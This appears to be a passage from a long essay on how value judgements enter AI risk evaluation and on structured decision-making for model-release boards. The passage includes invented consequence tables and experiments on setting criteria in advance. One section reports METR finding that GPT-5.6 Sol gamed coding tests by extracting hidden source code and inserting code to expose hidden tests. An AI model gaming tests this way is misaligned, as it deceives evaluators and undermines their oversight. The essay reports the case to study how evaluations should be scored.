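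This example supports Jeffrey, because Hong and colleagues published an estimate and an interval that readers with different values can use to reach different decisions. However, the 13% concerns help with a typical task in the trial, not the chance of a catastrophe. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the tasks as one continuous project, and the models date from mid-2025.

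### Values in the choice of method

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make long before they assess a hypothesis. As MacGillivray summarises her view, they have to choose models, interpret ambiguous data, pick numbers for uncertain quantities and weigh different kinds of evidence. Scientists can report a probability instead of accepting a hypothesis, but they still have to make these choices to produce it. Each choice can make a false alarm or a miss more likely.

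The trial by Hong and colleagues contains several such choices. For one task, keeping human cells alive and growing in the laboratory, they reported results both for everyone in the trial and for regular attenders. Among everyone, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, which just misses the usual 5% level of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Counting everyone preserves the benefits of random assignment, but the results for regular attenders give a better idea of what determined people could do, which may matter more for misuse.

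After the trial, the researchers also lowered the standard for success, cutting the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original requirement because of practical constraints in the experiment. They did this before anyone on the analysis team knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked the new standard to favour a particular result. This shows how *order* can help without *separation*. Someone still had to decide how much virus was enough, but the decision couldn't depend on which group's results it would improve.

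Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in science, as Magnus (2021) describes in *The scope of inductive risk*. Values play a *direct* role when a scientist believes something because it would be good if it were true. They play an *indirect* role when she uses them to decide how much evidence to require, given what would happen if she were wrong. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists decide what to believe.

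If the evaluator in the invented uplift study described earlier counts the borderline plans as successes because missing a danger would be terrible, her values play an indirect role. If she counts them as failures because she hopes the product will launch, her values play a direct role. The distinction is a sensible guide for an honest evaluator, but it is little help to an outsider, who sees only the score.

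A finding may reflect value judgements that the person reporting it did not make. Magnus gives the example of a student who uses the 5% significance level because a teacher said to, without knowing that it involves a trade-off. The student's result depends on how other people made that trade-off, perhaps decades ago. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for this. Similarly, an AI company that runs a standard safety test adopts the pass mark that the test's designers chose.

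MacGillivray thinks such conventions weaken the case for making individual scientists responsible for weighing errors. In many areas of regulation, official guidance already specifies which models and significance levels to use, so the responsibility lies with the institutions that wrote it. They have more time and authority than a single analyst to consider the consequences of each error. This seems right, though someone then has to review the conventions from time to time.

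### Reporting a range

In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science against this argument by appealing to hedged reporting. As MacGillivray describes this approach, scientists who face a choice of method can use several models instead of picking one, vary the uncertain inputs and report how the result changes. The second company's evaluators in the invented uplift study did this when they reported both possible increases, and their report is true whatever anyone thinks about how serious different errors are relative to each other.

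MacGillivray also discusses Betz's objection that scientists have no special expertise in ethics and do not represent the wider public, so it is unclear why their view of an acceptable error should count for more than anyone else's. Defenders of the argument from inductive risk often reply that citizens could help choose the values. But according to MacGillivray, public participation has mostly dealt with which questions to ask and which consequences matter, and has not extended to the technical work of drawing conclusions from data.

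MacGillivray proposes keeping values out of the estimates and putting them into an explicit decision analysis, which uses stated preferences to compare the options and their predicted consequences. He limits his claim to the analysis, synthesis and interpretation of evidence. He thinks it would be "ludicrous" to say that values could be kept out of choosing which risks to study, which options to consider or how to value the outcomes.

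One of MacGillivray's reasons is that risk assessors usually estimate how large a risk is and seldom just test whether it exists. Another is that people reuse risk assessments for purposes the original analysts never considered. If the analysts had raised an estimate as a precaution without saying so, a later user might unknowingly add a second safety margin. He also complains that philosophers tend to treat false alarms as costing only industry, when needless regulation can also divert public money from other uses.

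A full analysis of every uncertainty takes a lot of time and money, as MacGillivray acknowledges, so analysts who hedge have to decide which uncertainties deserve the effort. They also have to decide which methods are reasonable enough to include. If they include almost everything, the range may become too wide to be useful. If they leave out the methods that give alarming results, they make the same kind of judgement that hedging was supposed to avoid.

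### Whether values can be handed over

Betz and MacGillivray both rely on decision-makers being able to identify the values at stake and apply them separately. Winsberg doubts that anyone can do this. He argues that the values in science are too numerous and too precise for lists of them to work in practice, though many philosophers have suggested that scientists could list their values for the public or work from a list the public gives them.

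His simplest example is a pedestrian who asks an expert whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the pedestrian's life against her wish to get across. If she asks him to err on the side of safety, he still needs to know by how much. If he has two devices for measuring the truck's speed and one gives higher readings, he can't be certain from her request which to use, unless she wants safety above all else.

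Scientific models involve many more choices. Winsberg discusses a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, whose makers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Someone who cares a great deal about the very poorest would want that information, while someone who cares mainly about preventing deaths might prefer to leave it out because it could distract from a policy that saves lives. People might also weigh the harm to the poorest differently if it came in 2054 rather than 2024. Winsberg thinks even the modellers couldn't fully say how much their choice reflected their beliefs and how much it reflected preferences like these.

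He considers letting the public help make the methodological choices, without asking them for a list of values. But the scientists would first have to explain each choice, and he doubts they could do so neutrally.

Winsberg's argument suggests that listing every value is hopeless, but it is a weaker objection to a board that wants to settle only a few choices with large effects. For example, the choice between five and ten wealth groups might reflect many different values but hardly change the predicted number of deaths. The practical problem is finding the choices that change the result a lot, and AI evaluators recently faced one.

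### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

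METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes |
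|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair sample |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | A result counts however the model got it |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer reports that, by that measure, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests.

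Whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly is a factual question, which METR could investigate by fixing the loopholes and running the tasks again. But how to score the cheating also depends on what the measurement is for. An employer who wants to know how much work to delegate should probably count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about an AI system breaking rules to reach its goals might see finding a loophole as a dangerous ability in itself.

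Even after evaluators settle the purpose, they have to give an answer before they have resolved the facts. If they think a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, they have a reason to give more weight to the higher figures. Rudner described this judgement, and here evaluators make it during scoring, before anyone has a probability to report.

METR dealt with it much as Betz would recommend, by publishing all three figures and explaining where they came from. Winsberg thinks this kind of disclosure is nearly useless to a non-expert. Even if the truck expert says that his other measuring device would have given the opposite answer, the pedestrian can't tell whether either device is cautious enough for her. Likewise, METR's readers can see that the treatment of cheating changed the result enormously, but they can't tell which figure to act on. Together, the intervals run from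 5 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Reporting such a wide range is honest, but it gives a decision-maker almost no guidance.

METR therefore said that none of the figures was a robust measure of the model's abilities, and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be right, but METR had to judge how much weight to give this evidence, and it gave no probability that readers could compare with their own thresholds.

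METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested this model, and applying it gave a clear result of 11.3 hours. METR chose not to rely on that result because it depended so heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Following a fixed rule would have prevented METR from picking the most convenient score, but it would also have hidden the fact that the measurement had failed.

### Harms, effort and baselines

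Evaluators make some value judgements before they have any results, so better hedging can't remove them. They must decide which harms to test for, how hard to try to draw out an ability, and what to compare the model with. A board that has stated its risk objectives could make some of these decisions for them.

The *baseline* is the easiest to settle in advance. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, and blocked even the AI summaries in search results. This comparison measures what current AI models add to a world without them. To learn what its next model would add to the models already on sale, a developer would need a comparison group with access to those models. Neither baseline is more scientific than the other, but if a board says whether it wants to limit the total danger from AI or only the increase from a single release, evaluators can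 design the study to match.

Stated objectives could also strongly influence which harms evaluators test for, a choice that now seems to depend largely on what is easy to test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standardised tests. They found that 81% cover only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand, and that 79% report simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels they use. A model that fails ten tests for rude language could get the same score as one that fails ten tests for help with weapons.

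A board that has written down how it ranks harms could ask for tests that reflect the ranking, but it can't name a harm that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks that test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The board could set aside part of the testing budget for open-ended searches. The size of that part depends on how likely such surprises are, which is a question for the experts.

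How much effort evaluators should put into *elicitation*, or drawing out an ability, is harder to settle in advance. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because nobody asked it in the right way. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. More practice might have made a difference, although heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at the cell task, the only task with enough successes to check.

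An objective can specify whose use of the model matters. If a board is mainly worried about lone novices, a trial with untrained students is informative. If it is worried about a well-funded group, evaluators should use experts, specialised tools and much more time. But they still have to stop at some point, and each extra week of testing makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability but lengthens the delay. The board can say how bad a miss would be relative to a delay, but only people who have tested similar models can say how much another week is likely to reveal.

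Evaluators will face some choices that nobody foresaw, as METR did with the scale of the cheating. They can then report the result under each option, and the board can compare the results with a cost ratio it wrote down earlier. A board that wrote down only a capability threshold would have to decide how bad a miss is after seeing the results of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours.

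## How structured decision-making draws out objectives before the analysis

A board that agrees to state its objectives may still find it hard to do. Its members may disagree about what matters, name safeguards instead of goals, or say only that they want the model to be safe. Experiments suggest that people also leave out many objectives they later recognise as important. *Structured decision-making* is a procedure for dealing with these problems. The decision-makers first settle what they want to achieve and which options they have. Experts then predict how each option would perform on each objective, and the decision-makers weigh the results.

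The idea of starting with objectives owes much to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who called it *value-focused thinking* in a 1992 book. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) credits the book with a large change in how analysts work: they learned to consider objectives first, then work back to actions that might achieve them. People who start with options tend to compare only the ones they already know. Starting with values may help them think of options that nobody had noticed, as *Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023) points out.

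Gregory, Failing and colleagues wrote *Structured Decision Making* (2012), a handbook for groups who disagree about rivers, forests and endangered species. They describe the method in six steps and encourage groups to revise earlier steps as they learn more.

| Step | What it produces | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the decision | The choice to make, the deadline and the range of possible options | Decision-makers |
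| Define objectives and measures | A short list of objectives, each with a way to measure it | Decision-makers and affected groups, with technical help on the measures |
| Develop options | Several different courses of action | Everyone |
| Estimate consequences | A predicted result for each option on each objective | Technical experts |
| Weigh trade-offs and choose | A decision or a recommendation | Decision-makers |
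| Carry out, monitor and review | Evidence on whether the predictions were right | Managers and experts |

Technical experts take over at the fourth step, estimating consequences. Gregory and colleagues define experts broadly, so a local resident or Indigenous elder who knows a river well may count as one alongside a biologist.

### Separating ends from means

The way people frame a decision limits what they can find out later. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tries out a decision method on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants its software engineers to be more productive. The company could train its engineers, outsource some of the work or buy tools that don't use AI. Instead, it frames the decision as whether it can safely deploy AI coding agents. Even a careful assessment of that question will not show whether training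 would have brought the same benefit at less risk.

Suppose an AI developer has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the board asks "Should we release it?", the only answers are yes and no. If it instead asks how to make the model's abilities available over the next three months, it can consider options in between.

The developer's staff then list their concerns. One person worries that thieves will steal the model's weights, and another that the company's filters will miss harmful requests. A facilitator asks why each concern matters. Theft matters because a thief could remove the safeguards, which would let criminals use the model to attack hospitals, and patients could die. The facilitator stops asking there because preventing those deaths matters for its own sake.

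Preventing deaths is an *ends* objective, which people value for its own sake. Protecting the weights is a *means* objective, which they value because it helps achieve something else. If the board lists a means as an end, it may choose the option that best protects the weights even though criminals could get the same help through an ordinary account. Anthropic's focus on securing its weights, which worried Karnofsky, may have been an example.

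The same questions can show that people mean different things by the same word. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) gives the example of people who all want to protect biodiversity. One may care about a natural area, another about local property values and a third about the chance of finding a cancer cure. The directors of an AI company could likewise all support "safety" and disagree just as much about what it means.

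Sometimes people agree more than they expected. Gregory describes a dispute over how to clean up an estuary at Tillamook, Oregon, in which residents, government agencies and technical experts had different priorities. Detailed interviews showed that all three groups shared a small set of central concerns, which the organisers reduced to six objectives. The groups still disagreed about how important each one was. Gregory and colleagues deliberately leave that disagreement for later, since a group can agree that fish and electricity both matter without agreeing on how much of one to give up for the other.

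### Choosing a measure for each objective

Experts can't predict how an option will affect "safety" until someone says how to measure it. Gregory describes several kinds of measure. A *natural* measure is one in general use that everybody interprets the same way, such as dollars for profit. For the AI developer, the number of serious cyberattacks would be a natural measure of harm.

A *proxy* measure stands in for something hard to observe. When officials compared possible sites for hazardous waste in Washington state, an Indigenous nation agreed to use the distance from known sacred sites as one proxy for preserving its culture. None of those involved thought this distance captured cultural identity, but they all preferred using it to leaving culture out. A model's score on a hacking test is likewise a proxy for the damage people could do with the model.

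A *constructed* measure is a scale that people write for a particular decision. Gregory gives the example of a four-level scale for the health of a river ecosystem, running from no loss of salmon spawning area to a loss of more than 50 acres. An AI developer might write a similar scale for how easily it could reverse a release. At the best level, the company can cut off every user within an hour. At the worst, anyone can download the model, so the company can never get it back. Without such a scale, the board might ignore reversibility because it has no obvious unit.

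Gregory and colleagues report that a group takes much longer to choose measures than to agree on objectives. Choosing measures requires both technical knowledge and value judgement, so the board needs some expert help before the experts begin their own step. A security engineer can tell the directors that a hacking score is a poor guide to real attacks, but the directors have to decide whether an attack on a hospital should count the same as an attack on a shop.

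### A release decision in numbers

To develop options, Gregory and colleagues have groups design the best option for each objective while ignoring the others. These extremes are rarely good compromises, but people can combine parts of them. The AI developer's extremes might be releasing the model to everyone and holding it back for three months. A compromise would be to release it only to vetted users, such as the security teams of hospitals and banks.

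The company has two objectives, to prevent serious cyberattacks and to help defenders fix serious flaws in their software. Its experts predict the results of each option over the next three months and enter them in a *consequence table*, which shows how each option would affect each objective. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Full release | Vetted users only | Three-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
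| Extra serious attacks | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Serious flaws fixed with the model's help | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Score for harm avoided | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Score for benefit | 100 | 40 | 0 |

The scores put both objectives on the same scale. The worst result in each row gets 0, the best gets 100, and the others get proportional scores in between. Vetted release prevents 40 of the 50 attacks that would follow a full release, so it scores 80 for harm avoided. This scoring treats every attack as equally bad, which a real board might not accept.

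If a fourth option led to 15 attacks and 300 fixed flaws, the board could drop it without further analysis, because vetted release is better on both objectives. It could also ignore any objective on which all the options perform equally well.

The three remaining options involve a trade-off, so the board has to say how much each objective counts. If *w* is the weight on harm avoided, an option's total is

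*w* × (harm score) + (1 − *w*) × (benefit score).

| Weight on harm avoided | Full release | Vetted users only | Three-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **70** | 52 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | **60** | 50 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 68 | **70** |

The experts' predictions are the same in every row, but the best option is different in each. Vetted release is best for any weight between about 0.43 and 0.67, so two directors with weights of 0.45 and 0.65 would both choose it, even though they disagree considerably about values.

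Phillips describes a real board that settled a safety decision in much this way. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to redesign the company's best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user, but the board had rejected any change for 11 months. Phillips built a decision tree, a diagram that follows each choice through uncertain events to its financial results. At the next meeting, directors challenged probabilities and values in the tree, and Phillips recalculated the result each time. The old design had the better result only if he made three of the changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting. Because the tree measured results in money, the case offers little evidence about drawing out objectives, but it shows how a group can agree on what to do without agreeing on every number.

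Suppose the evaluators then find that criminals can take over vetted users' accounts more easily than expected. They raise the predicted number of attacks under vetted release from 10 to 20, which cuts its score for harm avoided from 80 to 60. With equal weights, all three options now score 50. A director with a weight of 0.3 still prefers full release and one with a weight of 0.7 still prefers the hold, but vetted release no longer has the single highest score at any weight.

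The evaluators changed a cell in the table, and the directors' weights stayed the same. If the company publishes the old and new tables with the weights, outsiders can see that new evidence changed its decision. They could not tell this from a capability threshold alone. Value judgements can still affect the number in a cell, as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so the table does not fully separate values from evidence.

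Weights can also help evaluators choose what to test. Gregory recommends asking whether new information could change the decision before paying for it. In the original table, a board with a weight of 0.3 on harm has no reason to commission more tests of vetted release, because even if vetted release led to no attacks, it would score only 58, against 70 for full release. For a board with a weight of 0.7, the same tests could change the decision, because vetted release would score higher than the hold if it led to 8 attacks instead of 10.

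### Setting the weights

The weight the directors give safety relative to benefit should depend on how much of each is at stake. Asking them only how important safety is compared with benefit leaves out those amounts. *Swing weighting* includes them by basing the weights on the range between the worst and best outcomes.

A facilitator asks the directors to imagine an option with the worst result on both objectives, 50 attacks and no fixed flaws. The directors choose which result they would move to its best level if they could move only one. They give that change 100 points and rate the other change against it. If they value avoiding 50 attacks and fixing 1,000 flaws equally, both changes get 100 points and each objective has a weight of 0.5. If avoiding the attacks gets 100 points and fixing the flaws gets only 43, the weight on harm avoided is 100 ÷ 143, or about 0.7.

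A weight of 0.5 therefore means that the directors would accept one more attack if it allowed defenders to fix at least 20 more flaws. Some directors might find it easier to discuss this exchange rate directly, using a technique that Gregory calls *even swaps*. The facilitator asks how many fixed flaws they would give up to avoid all 10 attacks under vetted release. If they say 200, vetted release is as good to them as an option with no attacks and 200 fixed flaws. That option is clearly better than the hold, which also has no attacks but fixes no flaws.

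The range matters if the evidence changes. Suppose new tests show that the model is much less useful to criminals, so full release would lead to only 10 attacks and vetted release to 2. The scores for harm avoided are still 0, 80 and 100, because vetted release still prevents four-fifths of the attacks. A board that keeps its weight of 0.5 will still choose vetted release, even though the danger has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

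That would be a mistake if the directors still think one attack is as bad as leaving 20 flaws unfixed. Avoiding 10 attacks is then worth fixing 200 flaws, compared with 1,000 for the full range of benefit, so the weight on harm should fall to 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.17. Full release now scores highest, with 83 points against 47 for vetted release and 17 for the hold.

A board that wants to commit itself before an evaluation could write down the exchange rate of 20 flaws per attack, or fix the two ends of each scale in advance and keep them there, but it should not write down only "0.5 on harm". With either of the first two, new evidence could change the decision without anyone having to choose new weights.

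Gregory and colleagues have groups agree on objectives before the analysis but weigh trade-offs only after seeing the predicted consequences. Many of these groups never use numerical weights. This order makes people less likely to overlook something they care about, but a director who wants a full release can still look at the predicted consequences and then argue for a weight of 0.3.

There is a good reason to wait, though. Gregory and colleagues cite research suggesting that people facing an unfamiliar choice form their preferences during the process instead of arriving with fixed ones. People may also find it hard to judge a number without something to compare it with. In an experiment Gregory describes, people said how much they would pay for two music dictionaries, one with more entries and the other with fewer defects. Those who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. When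 separate groups each saw only one, people offered more for the one with fewer defects, probably because they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

The directors could have the same trouble with 50 attacks. As a compromise, they could practise on a table of invented results that covers a plausible range, then record their exchange rate before the real results arrive.

### Water-use planning in British Columbia

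The best-known uses of structured decision-making concern rivers. In the 1990s, people in British Columbia disagreed about how the electricity utility, BC Hydro, should run its dams. Holding back water for power can leave too little for fish, and changes that help fish can cost the province money.

A pilot process on the Alouette River brought together a committee of 20 people who represented the various interests. The committee initially disagreed a great deal. With technical help, its members settled on five objectives:

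- avoid harm from flooding
- promote recreation
- promote the health and biological productivity of the river
- avoid cost increases for the province's residents
- promote flexibility, learning and adaptive management

They used these objectives to set out the pros and cons of different plans for running the dam. According to Gregory, they then reached a consensus on water flows and how to manage them, and recommended it to the provincial regulator. The objective of learning led the committee to add continuing studies of the new flows and a council of community and government representatives to act on the results. *Democratizing Risk Management* (McDaniels, Gregory and Fields, 1999) presents the case as a success.

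British Columbia later used the method at other facilities. Gregory and colleagues report that it produced 23 water-use plans and that committees reached consensus at all but one of the facilities. Government guidelines required each committee to consider electricity revenues, fisheries, flooding and First Nations, the Indigenous communities on whose territory the dams often stand. Committees could add other concerns, but rebuilding a dam was outside their remit.

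Gregory and colleagues describe a typical case in which the participants included the utility, fish and wildlife regulators, the provincial treasury board, local communities and a First Nation. They agreed on seven objectives and a measure for each, such as square metres of spawning habitat for river fish and days of access per year for culturally important sites. Small groups designed "fish friendly" and "power friendly" plans, and the full committee combined the best parts over several rounds. Some changes helped both fish and power. The committee dropped flooding from the comparison early because none of the plans affected it.

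These reports come mostly from people who practise and promote the method, and don't compare the rivers with similar ones where people simply negotiated. Gregory and colleagues accept that the programme succeeded for many reasons. Vanderwal (1999), in *Negotiating restoration*, drew mainly on interviews with participants and gives a more mixed view of the Alouette process. He found that it involved a wide range of people, shared important information and led to a plan that was carried out. But he also found that it failed to recognise existing community organisations, resisted involving the public in technical studies, paid too little attention to cultural differences and had limited accountability to the wider public.

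The committees also had some advantages that an AI company's board lacks. They could change a river's flow, watch what happened and change it again, whereas a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Their members had opposing interests, so anyone who tried to adjust the trade-offs to suit one side would have met resistance. The directors of an AI company are more likely to have similar interests, and most of the people at risk take no part in the board's decisions.

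### Cost, participation and late objectives

The method can be slow. Some plans in British Columbia took three or four meetings over four to six months, while others took a dozen or more over one to two years. Gregory thinks the method usually adds little to the cost of the whole project, and Gregory and colleagues say that half a day can be enough to clarify a simple decision. But new AI models can arrive within months of each other. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released its successor in September. A developer that started over for each model would probably not finish before the next one came out. It could instead draw up its objectives and measures once, review them every year or so, and ask its experts for new estimates with each release.

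Deciding whom to invite is harder. The list of objectives depends on who is present, so the safety of small hospitals may not appear on it unless somebody speaks for them. The textbook chapter *Decision Framing* notes that a committee can discuss a problem in depth but hears from fewer people than a public consultation. Some participants may also be unable to follow the analysis. Rossi, Ala-aho and colleagues (2013) complain that related methods, when used in water planning, are often too technical for all the participants to understand. Advisory committees can also blur responsibility for a decision, so Gregory advises telling members at the start whether they are deciding or only recommending.

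Some objectives emerge only when people see the options, as in the earlier example of a release to vaccine laboratories. Gregory expects people's early trade-offs to differ, sometimes considerably, from their later ones, and he regards this as learning. If a company keeps dated versions of its list of objectives, with a reason for each change, outsiders can at least see whether a late objective favoured the option the company already wanted.

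Writing objectives down can also make people feel that they are no longer open to discussion. *DISCERN* (2024) tested a decision-support tool with managers, who found it easier to express their objectives with the tool than with spreadsheets alone. But tables made the objectives seem final, and some managers kept them vague so that colleagues could still compromise. Vagueness may help in a discussion among colleagues, but evaluators can't test a model against an objective that the board has deliberately kept vague.

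Some people refuse to make trade-offs, especially when lives are at stake. Gregory discusses research by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on *protected values*, which people will not exchange for anything else, least of all money. Someone with such a value may think that breaking a moral rule once is as bad as breaking it a hundred times. No weight between 0 and 1 can represent such a value. The psychologist Philip Tetlock predicts that politicians who face such choices will try to delay them, hide their part in them or avoid a clear recommendation. Company directors have similar reasons to avoid putting a number on deaths.

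Refusing to discuss trade-offs does not always mean that someone holds a protected value. At Tillamook, many people refused at first, but most agreed to take part after the organisers gave them a workbook with consequence tables and space to explain their choices. Several said they had objected to a process that ignored their concerns, not to trade-offs themselves. If someone does hold an absolute rule, the group can use it to exclude options instead of weighting it.

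### Uses in AI governance

There seems to be no published case of an AI developer or regulator using the full method to decide on a model's release or to write a rule. Companies publish little about how their boards reach decisions, so some may have used it privately. Ziosi and colleagues consider it largely untested whether cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and multi-criteria methods suit the most advanced AI.

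Researchers have tried parts of the method. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) deals with objectives and measures, using the example of a rail company considering an AI system for hiring staff. The people affected say what matters to them, such as whether the tool creates extra work, and evaluators turn these priorities into things they can measure, such as productivity. Because the decision concerns one tool in one workplace, the people affected are much easier to identify than they are for a general-purpose model.

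*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compares combinations of policies for reducing the harm that generative AI does to the media. It assesses them on how much harm they prevent, how much experts think they cost and how highly the public ranks them. Changing the weights on these criteria changed which policies were judged worthwhile, and a heavy weight on preventing harm favoured adopting more of them. Some policies did well under all the weightings, so people with different values could support them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a tool for scoring AI policy proposals. It acknowledges that the tool's weights reflect contested judgements and invites users to substitute their own.

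*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) estimates the expected value of using an AI system separately for the intended beneficiaries and for the people who decide to deploy it. In many settings, the system would help the beneficiaries but leave the decision-makers much worse off, because they are blamed for mistakes that would not have happened without AI. A developer with a valuable model to sell may have the opposite incentive. Either way, a consequence table with a single row for "benefit" would hide the conflict between the two groups' objectives.

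*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) observes that many of AI companies' release requirements act as gates, so failing one critical check blocks a model however well it does on the others. In a weighted total, by contrast, a large enough benefit can make up for any amount of harm.

A company could use both weights and a limit. Suppose the board in the release example had also set a limit of 15 extra attacks. That would rule out full release, with 50, even for directors who put a weight of only 0.3 on harm. Those directors would then choose vetted release over the hold, by 52 points to 30. When the evaluators raised their estimate for vetted release from 10 attacks to 20, the limit would rule that out too, leaving only the hold, whatever the weights.

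## Experiments on committing to criteria before seeing results

The case for setting a limit in advance assumes that people who see the results first will adjust their standards to fit them. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested versions of this assumption, but their studies involved job applicants, business students and heart drugs, not boards deciding whether to release an AI model. Some of the experiments are also relevant to whether a board knows what it wants well enough to commit to a limit.

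### Hiring criteria that follow the candidate

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen came closest to testing the assumption directly in their 2005 paper *Constructed Criteria*. They asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. For the job of police chief, some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied which sex had which strength. Participants read the applications accurately but tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the bias disappeared.

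This resembles a board that accepts its experts' estimate of the risk and then decides that the risk is tolerable. Outsiders would struggle to catch such a board because its reasoning could be defensible, like the view that a police chief needs a good education. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing people who had seen the same strengths attached to different applicants. Nobody can make that comparison for a single model release, but a company could ask outside reviewers to judge the results without telling them whose model produced them.

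The participants had no money at stake, so the temptation for an AI company's board is probably stronger. They also knew nothing about the applicants' sex when they committed to their criteria, whereas a board can often guess how its next model will perform. They had little opportunity to go back on those criteria, while a board can vote to change its limit. One set of experiments on individuals gives reason to think that prior commitment can help, but not that it would completely remove the bias in a company.

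### Objectives people leave out

A board can only commit to objectives it has thought of. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and marked which of these matched objectives on their own list.

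In the first study, 62 students considered how to choose a business school, a decision they had already made. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their own five most important objectives.

Students might have ranked their own ideas highly to look competent, so in the second study Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking 70 other students to rank their objectives. By then it was harder to remember which ones they had come up with. This time, 35% had not come up with the objective they ranked first.

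The third study involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and still came up with an average of only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and their own at 7.4. They gave only 2.9 to an objective the researchers had made up as a check, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw.

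The paper's evidence from a company is weaker. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen others, and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%. The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but unlike the students, they did not each tick the objectives they personally shared. A combined list also gets longer with every person interviewed, which lowers each person's percentage even if nobody has forgotten anything.

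An AI company's board would probably leave out objectives too. The students could recognise a missing objective when they saw it because it concerned their own lives. But many of the objectives at stake in a model release belong to other people, such as hospital patients, and directors may not recognise those even on a list. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions.

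### Prompts that lengthen the list

Asking people to check their work does very little. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, then gave each student one of six prompts at random. The students listed an average of 6.4 objectives before the prompt.

| Prompt | Average number added | Students who added any |
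|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.6 | 20% |
| Research shows that people miss more than half, so add any others | 2.8 | 88% |
| The same message, with a request for at least three more | 3.1 | 87% |
| The same message, with a request for at least six more | 3.9 | 94% |
| The same message, with a request for at least nine more | 4.9 | 87% |
| The same message, with four categories to consider | 3.6 | 81% |

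Telling students that their lists were probably incomplete made the biggest difference. The students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9).

However, a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. In another experiment in the same paper, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Students given categories to fill in listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives from the master list. The categories seem to have led students to describe the same concerns in more detail.

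Seeing examples first made students miss more objectives. Those who started with four sample objectives missed an average of 10.8, perhaps because the samples led them to focus on similar ideas. A board that begins with another company's list of dangers might miss some for the same reason.

Bond and colleagues recommend that each member of a group first write a list of objectives alone, then try to double it, and then discuss it with the others. They did not test this sequence on groups, but it would take a board little effort. Members could read sample lists from other companies last, to fill gaps without narrowing their own thinking.

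### Preferences that form during the choice

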